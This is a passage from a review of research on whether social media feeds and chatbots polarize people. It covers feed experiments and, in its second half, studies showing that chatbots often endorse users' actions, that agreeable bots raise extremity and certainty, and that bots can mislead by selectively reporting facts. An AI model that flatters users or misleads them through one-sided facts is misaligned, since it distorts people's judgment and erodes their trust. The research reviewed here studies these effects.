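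TikTok looks similar on some subjects. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts run by language models, which reacted to each video as a user with a given opinion might. TikTok quickly moved them towards popular, safe topics. Politics was an exception. The accounts kept receiving a lot of it, but they gradually saw more videos from the side they opposed. The researchers suggest that current events may have caused this. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), automated accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not receive meaningfully personalized political recommendations, so the researchers had to train them more actively.

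Other audits of TikTok found a tilt towards one party. Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, ran 323 experiments in three states, using automated accounts that viewed about 394,000 videos. The imbalance remained after they allowed for likes, views and followers, and it came mainly from videos attacking the other party. The Insider reports that 78% of TikTok's political recommendations in one study in Germany featured content linked to the far-right party AfD. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of all political content on TikTok was linked to the AfD.

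Such a tilt would support a Republican's existing views and challenge a Democrat's, so it is closer to a general shift than to reinforcement. The newer audits therefore provide little evidence that feeds gradually lead each user towards their own extreme, but they suggest that a feed can favour one side for reasons other than the user's taste. These audits rely on automated accounts, and nobody has yet run the counterfactual comparison on TikTok with real users' histories.

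## Did recommenders change what people believe?

To find out whether a feed changes people's opinions, researchers have to alter the feeds of a randomly chosen group, leave other people's alone, and compare the two groups' opinions afterwards. The groups start out alike, so a later difference probably comes from the feed. Several teams have done this on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, and on a copy of YouTube.

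The studies use different questionnaire scales, so many report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group past about 4% of the others, and an effect of 0.03 moves them past about 1%.

Most of the teams also measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing political side, usually by asking participants to rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100 degrees. Affective polarization is different from belief reinforcement. The woman who suspects the flu vaccine is unsafe could come to despise people who trust it without becoming any surer that she is right.

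### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest experiments were a collaboration between academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis, took no money from Meta, and could publish whatever they found.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The change had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or polarization, although one hypothesis, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, was that it would reduce polarization over political issues. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more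 political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment over the same three months that tested the echo chamber idea more directly. The researchers used Facebook's estimates of each user's politics, and scored pages and groups by the politics of their audiences. The median American user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other political side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

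The researchers then pushed everything from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of their 23,377 participants.

| Source of content | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

None of the eight measures of attitude, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight measures. The other estimate, for views of candidates and voting, was 0.056, so if anything, people who saw less like-minded content may have become slightly more partisan. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little knowledge of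 politics.

The change to participants' political reading was smaller than it looks in the table, because most of what people see on Facebook isn't political. Participants' views of like-minded content fell from 143 a day to 92. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median American user saw, so if participants' feeds were similar, the experiment removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Participants also reacted at a higher rate to the like-minded posts they still saw.

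Nyhan and colleagues also chose, for ethical reasons, to reduce like-minded content in the experiment rather than increase it. They acknowledge that the two changes may not have equal and opposite effects. Adding like-minded posts could increase polarization more than removing them reduces it.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

The academics' announcement, CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), limited the finding about attitudes to "consenting study participants". Meta went further and cited the chronological-feed paper to support its position that Facebook does not polarize Americans.

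Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Meta had changed its algorithm during the experiment. The company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the Facebook feed to hold back false claims of voter fraud around the election. For part of the study, Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm altered to limit such claims. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. *Science*, which had published Guess and colleagues' paper, printed the letter with an editorial. The editorial warned that the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It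 Isn't Polarizing*.

Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's figure by 24% throughout the study, the gap without them would have been roughly 22%. The gap without the changes was probably between these two figures, because the measured drop began almost halfway through the experiment and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. A surge of false election stories could also have hidden some of the changes' effect.

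Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, not what they believed, so their letter doesn't show that Facebook's usual algorithm polarizes people, only that the experiment can't rule this out. The like-minded experiment is less vulnerable to this objection because both groups used the algorithmic feed and the emergency changes presumably affected both.

### Short sessions on a copy of YouTube

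In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made recommendations more one-sided, which the Facebook researchers had avoided doing. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants then chose each following video from four recommendations, and watched up to five videos in all. In the balanced version of the site, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video the participant had just watched, compared with three in the slanted version.

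The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), Liu and colleagues found only two significant effects of the slanted recommendations. Both were in the same minimum-wage experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

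In a fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a sequence that became steadily more extreme, while others watched one that stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequence had no detectable extra effect. However, moderates ended up more conservative after conservative videos than after liberal ones, so the questionnaire could detect changes in opinion.

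The four experiments recruited 8,883 people, and the first three could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. An effect of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. The slanted recommendations could have had a smaller effect, which could matter if it accumulated. Suppose each session moved a viewer by 0.01. If none of the change faded, thirty sessions would move her by 0.3, almost a third of the scale. If half of the accumulated change faded before each new session, she would never move by more than 0.02. Liu and colleagues can't tell which is closer to the truth, because participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and answered the questions immediately afterward.

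The experiments could also have missed a large effect on a few people. If 1% of viewers moved by 0.5 and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.005. The difference between the two versions of the site was fairly mild, at one recommendation in four, and the recommendations were not based on participants' viewing history.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Nyhan and colleagues chose which posts to demote by author, while Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues chose posts by content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and passed the posts to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship.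 The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

The study ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. For three days they saw their normal feeds. For the next seven days, some participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, while others had extra hostile posts added that matched their own politics. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

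| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 degrees |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 degrees |

The effects were similar for both parties, but the estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the second, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large as estimated. Adding about 11 hostile posts a day had roughly as large an effect as demoting 85. This would fit the suspicion that adding divisive material has a larger effect than removing it, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that.

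Participants also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through feeds with extra hostile posts, and less when those posts were gone. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, the day after the study ended. The difference in warmth remained, but Piccardi and colleagues did not check how long it lasted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether a feed could have such effects over a longer period. Their extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people who used those sites on a computer, for up to six months around the 2024 election. The study included 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept their ordinary feeds. The rest had one of five alternatives:

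- Two rankings promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. One of them also demoted insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- A fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics.

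Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Only the ranking that demoted insults and outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044) had significant effects individually.

A fall of 1.5 degrees is very small on a 100-degree scale, though Stray and colleagues point out that it reverses two and a half years of growth in the United States, where the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year. The gap was also one of ten outcomes they examined. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not change. The result is more believable because all five rankings had effects in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar.

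Six months of exposure to an altered feed did not have a larger effect on affective polarization than the seven days in the study by Piccardi and colleagues, which suggests that the influence may level off fairly soon. The comparison is loose, because the two teams altered feeds in different ways and the extension did not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

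Guess and colleagues studied what happens when people stop using an algorithmic feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues also studied what happens when people start using one. In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers recruited 4,965 American users, about a quarter of whom had been using the chronological feed, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

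This created two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who had started with the chronological feed, some switched the algorithm on and the rest kept the chronological feed. Among the 3,759 who had started with the algorithm, some switched it off. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, and asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
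|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on made opinions more conservative. For example, 25% of those who switched it on thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. A full reversal would have changed the combined measure by −0.12, but it changed by +0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

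Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. Compared with the chronological feed, it raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and the share of posts from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share from news organizations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Some users then followed the kinds of accounts the algorithm had promoted. By the end of the study, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't.

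Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. To isolate this effect, the researchers compared the chronological feeds that the two groups had, or would have had, at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched the algorithm on. A user who later switches the algorithm off therefore stops getting its suggestions but still sees posts from the accounts she found through it.

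This could explain why switching off Meta's algorithms had no effect on political attitudes. Participants had used Facebook or Instagram before the experiment began, and may already have been following whatever the algorithms had led them to. The explanation is plausible but unproven. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond, such as wanting more control over what they read. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but not for personality. The comparison of chronological feeds also relies on a small subset of participants who installed a browser extension.

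### Did X reinforce beliefs or shift them?

An algorithm that moves people in a conservative direction may be shifting people generally rather than reinforcing what they already believe. Suppose a typical liberal starts at 30 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), and a typical conservative starts at 70. A feed could affect them in several ways.

| Pattern | Liberal moves from 30 to | Conservative moves from 70 to | Change in average | Change in gap |
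|---|---|---|---|---|
| General shift | 35 | 75 | +5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement on both sides | 25 | 75 | 0 | +10 |
| Only the conservative moves | 30 | 75 | +2.5 | +5 |

The average alone can be misleading. It rises when both people shift the same way, even though the liberal's belief has weakened, and it stays the same when both people's beliefs grow stronger.

X's feed looks more like a source of a general conservative shift than of reinforcement. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. If it had just given everyone more of their own side, the conservative share would have fallen for Democrats. However, the algorithm did favour activists from each user's own side.

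The changes in opinion look more like the table's last row. They came mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. For Republicans, this may well have been reinforcement, since the new posts supported a side they already favoured. The change among Independents is harder to interpret because they started with a mixture of views. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare such groups reliably.

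The studies by Nyhan and Liu are better tests of reinforcement. Nyhan's Facebook study measured how extreme and how consistently partisan people's views were, so it should have detected a change even if the two sides moved in opposite directions. Liu's YouTube study analysed liberals and conservatives separately. The second pattern in the table appeared in neither study. Liu's two significant effects were both shifts to the right, and only one was among people who already held conservative views.

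### What the experiments could not test

All of these experiments took place in the United States, and most asked about party politics around an election, when opinions may be especially hard to change. People may be easier to influence on subjects they have thought about less. Liu and colleagues chose not to study vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons, so we can learn little from their results about how recommendations would affect someone who has begun to doubt the flu vaccine.

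The experiments on real platforms also changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users, so they could not show how creators would respond if everyone's feed changed. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have larger effects if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators might then make more constructive posts.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect of long exposure, especially from a young age. Most participants were adults who had already used these platforms before the researchers changed anything. Suppose a feed shapes someone's politics between the ages of 13 and 25. Changing it for three months when he is 30 might have no effect, and the experiment would miss the earlier influence because the control group would have grown up with similar feeds. Nyhan and colleagues found that people's responses did not vary with age or with how long they had been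 on Facebook, but those were responses to a three-month change and don't measure the effects of the years before it.

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform come somewhat closer to an answer, because they also cut people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook lose their friends' posts, groups and advertisements along with its recommendations, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the recommender. They also last only weeks, and participants keep whatever beliefs they formed before they left. Nobody has randomly assigned young people to different feeds and followed them into adulthood.

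## Do conversations with chatbots harden beliefs or soften them?

Experiments have produced evidence that chatbots can harden beliefs and that they can soften them, largely because the experiments test different chatbots. Some use a default model, meaning a chatbot as its maker ships it, while others instruct the chatbot to agree or argue with the user. People who talk to a chatbot told to agree usually end up more confident than people who talk to one told to disagree. Default models tend to favour the user's side, but there is little evidence that a short conversation with one makes people's opinions more extreme. In one large experiment, such conversations drew people's decisions closer together. Batista and Griffiths's number-guessing game is a partial exception, since the default model left people slightly more confident in guesses that were mostly wrong.

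### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the methods. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, then rated both again. One group talked to the default model, a second to a version instructed to affirm their views, and a third to a version instructed to question them. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

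*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot left attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These averages are small. A change of 2.68 points would result if about a quarter of people moved ten points and the rest didn't move.

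The default model did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret the results the same way, and add that even the instructed chatbots shifted attitudes only in some cases. The first experiment had only about 270 people per group, so it could easily have missed a weak effect of the default model.

The third experiment tested the effects of a chatbot's facts and its validation separately. It used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and assigned each participant an agreeable or a disagreeable chatbot. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeable one held more extreme attitudes afterwards than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots gave no facts, the two groups did not differ in how extreme their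 attitudes were. Validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

If this holds for other subjects, a chatbot that calls the woman's doubts about the flu vaccine "completely understandable" might please her without changing her mind. One that lists five reports of side effects in a neutral tone but leaves out the trials could still strengthen her suspicion. This second chatbot resembles the "factual" bot in Chandra and colleagues' model, a bot that misleads by choosing what to report.

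Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In that same model, a simulated user who has been warned about sycophancy protects herself by noticing when the bot agrees too readily. Someone who takes agreement as a sign of fairness would not notice this, so a warning might protect real people less than it protects the simulated user.

### Personal conflicts

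Many people ask chatbots about quarrels with friends, partners and colleagues, where no fact-check can settle who is right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They found that the models did so "49% more often than humans".

The paper's 49% appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that figure. The average difference was 48, and a caption by the technology site The Decoder gives the range as 38 to 55 percentage points. The models therefore endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 48% would have brought them only to 58%. Semafor's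 *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) also describes the models as twice as likely as humans to take the user's side.

The headline figure of 49 seems to be the average of this 48 and the results of two other tests, 51 and 47. One test used only Reddit posts whose authors other readers had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models endorsed 51% of these authors. The other test used statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, and 47% is simply how often the models endorsed them. The 49 therefore does not come from a single comparison between models and people.

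The endorsement rates also leave out replies that took no explicit side. On the 3,027 requests for advice, the typical model explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action in only 885 replies, fewer than a third. The tests included older models such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family. The newer models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined differed greatly in how often they agreed inappropriately.

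Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from Reddit in which other readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after endorsement than after criticism.

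| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to AI or to a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were substantial even for real conflicts, where they were smallest, perhaps because people remember far more about their own conflicts than they tell a chatbot. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those the chatbot had endorsed apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those it had criticized.

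A warm, human-like tone did not change the effect on people's judgments. Participants trusted the adviser more when told that a human, rather than an AI, had written the reply, but endorsement influenced them about as much in both cases. Endorsement had more influence on those who considered the adviser objective. Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", much as participants in the political experiments saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased.

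These experiments can't show whether endorsement hardened people's views or criticism softened them, because every participant received one or the other. In the live chats, participants' belief that they were right averaged about 5.2 after endorsement and 4.2 after criticism. If people who had talked to nobody would also have averaged 5.2, the endorsing chatbot had no effect and the critical one caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues found no easy way around this problem, because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. The comparison is still useful because the endorsing chatbot took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do. It suggests that someone who asks such a model about a quarrel will be less willing to apologize than if the model had challenged them.

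### Decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann did include a condition with no chatbot in their experiment on 30 kinds of decision. After participants stated a leaning, such as giving a stranger a little money or a lot, the researchers randomly assigned them to no conversation, a conversation with a chatbot prompted to behave like a typical consumer product, or one with a more sycophantic version. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

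Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, with both sides moving by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. The chatbot came close to significantly widening the gap in only one task, putting a price on two bags of coffee.

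The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". This raised the share of its arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%. With this version, the gap between the two sides was 1.00, statistically indistinguishable from the gap with no chatbot, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the conversation.

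Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what a sycophantic chatbot would do. Some 82% predicted that it would push people further apart, and only 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the one observed in the experiment. This comparison used a slightly different measure, which put the narrowing at 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.22. It replaced three yes-or-no choices with ratings of certainty, because someone already leaning towards "yes" can't give a more extreme answer to a yes-or-no question. Only six experts predicted both that an ordinary sycophantic chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy itself pushes them apart.

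The researchers think neglected counterarguments outweigh the flattery, which could happen even if the chatbot isn't balanced. If it gives the woman three familiar reasons to skip her flu jab and two new reasons to have it, the new ones could matter more. Other results fit this explanation. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had no chatbot. The chatbot brought people's views together less in tasks where more of its arguments supported their leaning. Flattery predicted this less well, which agrees with the finding by Rathje and colleagues that one-sided facts change attitudes but validation alone does not.

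The chatbot may also pull everyone towards the same answer. According to Semafor, the Financial Times' data editor argues that chatbots tend to steer people towards mainstream and expert opinion. This could bring opposite sides together, but it would move everyone in the same direction, so on flu vaccines it would weaken the woman's suspicion and strengthen her doctor's confidence.

People also became 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that they had made the right choice after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, even though they had on average moved away from their first leaning. An experiment that measured only certainty might have recorded this as hardening. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further but apparently improved accuracy less.

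Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity or self-image. Someone who has warned her whole family about vaccines has more pride invested in that belief than most people have in a stock-market forecast.

### Chatbots that argue back

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can weaken a firmly held belief comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to talk them out of the belief. Belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can change minds when instructed to, but a model without such instructions may argue less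 persistently against a user's belief.

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tried something similar with political opinions. They recruited 1,035 Americans and had GPT-4o mini argue against participants' most polarized views on subjects such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version of the chatbot was firm and direct, while another acknowledged the participant's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group had a pleasant nonpolitical conversation, which matters because a friendly chat alone might put people in a more moderate mood.

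People who faced counter-arguments held less extreme views afterwards than the control group. The version that listened and asked questions also made people warmer towards human opponents, more willing to talk to them, and readier to admit the limits of their own knowledge. The chatbot's manner therefore mattered most for people's feelings about the other side. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) studied hostility between parties on its own, with 1,069 Democrats and Republicans. Some spent five minutes learning about immigration from a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party, while others debated whether cats or dogs are better. Participants could then choose between talking to someone from the other side and reflecting on their own mortality. This kind of hostility can fall without anyone changing their mind about immigration.

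In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed participants' views shifted their opinions more than the other chatbots did, even though participants trusted it less and thought it communicated worse. Those who had talked to a chatbot that reinforced their views expressed more agreement with the other participants in a later discussion.

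People can also fail to notice that a chatbot disagrees with them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gave chatbots a political party as well as an opinion and asked participants whether the chatbot had mostly agreed with them. Most answered correctly, but they were worse at recognizing disagreement than agreement, especially when the chatbot belonged to their own party. The researchers suspect that the chatbot's respectful tone made the disagreement harder to notice.

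In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. The chatbots influenced attitudes overall, but the transcripts suggested that people with extreme views may harden their views when a chatbot disagrees. This is compatible with the findings of Hruschka and Appel, whose participants discussed the views on which they were most polarized, since a group can become more moderate on average while some members harden. The evidence for hardening comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, so it is weaker than the evidence for the average effect.

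*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people persuade themselves by arguing for what they already believe. In the study, 527 Americans were asked to argue either for or against their own position on issues such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other side, while 58 wrote an essay alone. Among people defending their own position, those who faced the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the opposing view than those who wrote essays. It made no difference whether the chatbot treated the exchange as a debate to win or a joint discussion.

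In debates with a chatbot, people who argued against their own position changed their views less than people who defended it. Studies of classroom debate had led the researchers to expect the reverse. The chatbot gave people who defended their own side the opposing case, but it gave people who argued against themselves arguments for what they already thought. People who defended their own position also lost some support for democratic norms compared with the essay writers.

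### Why do the results differ?

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the chatbot's instructions and the comparison group are clear.

| Study | Outcome | Compared with | Default or ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Extremity of political attitudes | Chat about pets | No significant rise | More extreme |
| Cheng and colleagues | Belief in being right in a conflict | Chatbot that criticizes | Not tested | Stronger belief |
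| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap between choices | No chat | Smaller gap | No significant change |

The results in the first and third rows still differ for chatbots instructed to agree. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference. Even the more sycophantic chatbot in the decision experiment gave almost a quarter of its arguments for the other side. A chatbot told to affirm someone's view of gun control may give fewer opposing arguments, or none.

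The topics also differed. Americans have heard the main arguments about guns and abortion many times, so a chatbot can raise fewer points they haven't considered than it can for someone dividing a budget in an unfamiliar game. If new information offsets the effect of a chatbot agreeing with its user, it should do so less in politics. This would explain why a default model narrowed the gap in decisions but had no clear effect on political extremity. The sceptic probably falls between these cases, because she knows the case against the vaccine well but may never have looked at the trials.

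The studies also measured different things. A person can become surer of an opinion without changing it, or become surer after moving towards the centre. The two studies' results on certainty are closer than the table suggests, because chatbots told to agree raised certainty in both. But the decision experiment measured certainty about the final choice, so some of the rise came from people who had changed their minds.

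A convincing test would compare the same people's responses on the same subject after no chat, a chat with a default model, a chat with a model told to agree, and a chat with a model told to disagree. It would measure opinion, certainty and behaviour separately. Rathje and colleagues' first two experiments came closest to this, but they measured attitudes and not behaviour.

### Do users want more agreement?

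If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, companies have a reason to build more sycophantic ones. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones, trusted the endorsing chatbot more, and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it. Participants in the political experiments also chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones.

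Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite when they compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, but participants' answers about wanting the same chatbot again might be acted on, because the researchers implemented the choices of a randomly selected 1% of them. The difference between models was larger, with participants rating GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o.

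Both findings can be true if people like some agreement but not unlimited agreement. The first two teams compared agreement with opposition, and most people would rather not have a chatbot oppose them. The third compared moderate and high levels of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to the level users like best.

How much people like a sycophantic chatbot may also depend on which part of sycophancy they notice. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Readers thought better of chatbots that seemed excited, thought worse of obsequious ones and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement.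 They also tended to see sycophantic chatbots as empathetic, so users might miss the warmth if a company removed sycophancy. However, these readers were judging someone else's conversation, and flattery may be easier to spot when it is aimed at another person.

*Designed to Agree*, an article on chatbots and polarization, reports that respondents in a study by the Collective Intelligence Project said they wanted more challenge and correction. This need not conflict with users' preference for agreeable chatbots in experiments. Many participants believed the agreeable chatbot was honest, and someone with that belief can choose it while sincerely wanting an honest adviser.

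Companies do not yet seem to be competing to make their chatbots more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there was no significant trend towards more one-sided replies after 2024. People wanted a chatbot most for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, not mainly when it was likely to make them more extreme. Participants who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than occasional users did. This is mildly reassuring about heavy users, but they chose to use AI often and may differ from other people in ways the researchers did not measure.

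### What happens after the first conversation?

Almost all of these experiments consist of a few minutes of conversation followed immediately by a questionnaire. A small change could fade by the next morning, or it could grow if the person returns to the subject. The two-month follow-up on conspiracy theories is reassuring evidence that a correction can last, but we can't infer from it whether the effects of agreement last as long.

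Zhu and colleagues brought their participants back after 14 days. The second session covered different political issues, so it can't show whether the first change of opinion lasted or whether a second conversation on the same issue would have added to it. Over those two weeks, people who had argued against their own position with the chatbot became slightly more inclined to take other people's perspectives. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the comparison group had only ten people.

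Conlon and Schwardmann had each participant complete ten tasks, and the chatbot's effect did not weaken from the first to the last. But each task covered a new subject, with new considerations the participant might have overlooked, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone keeps returning to the same subject.

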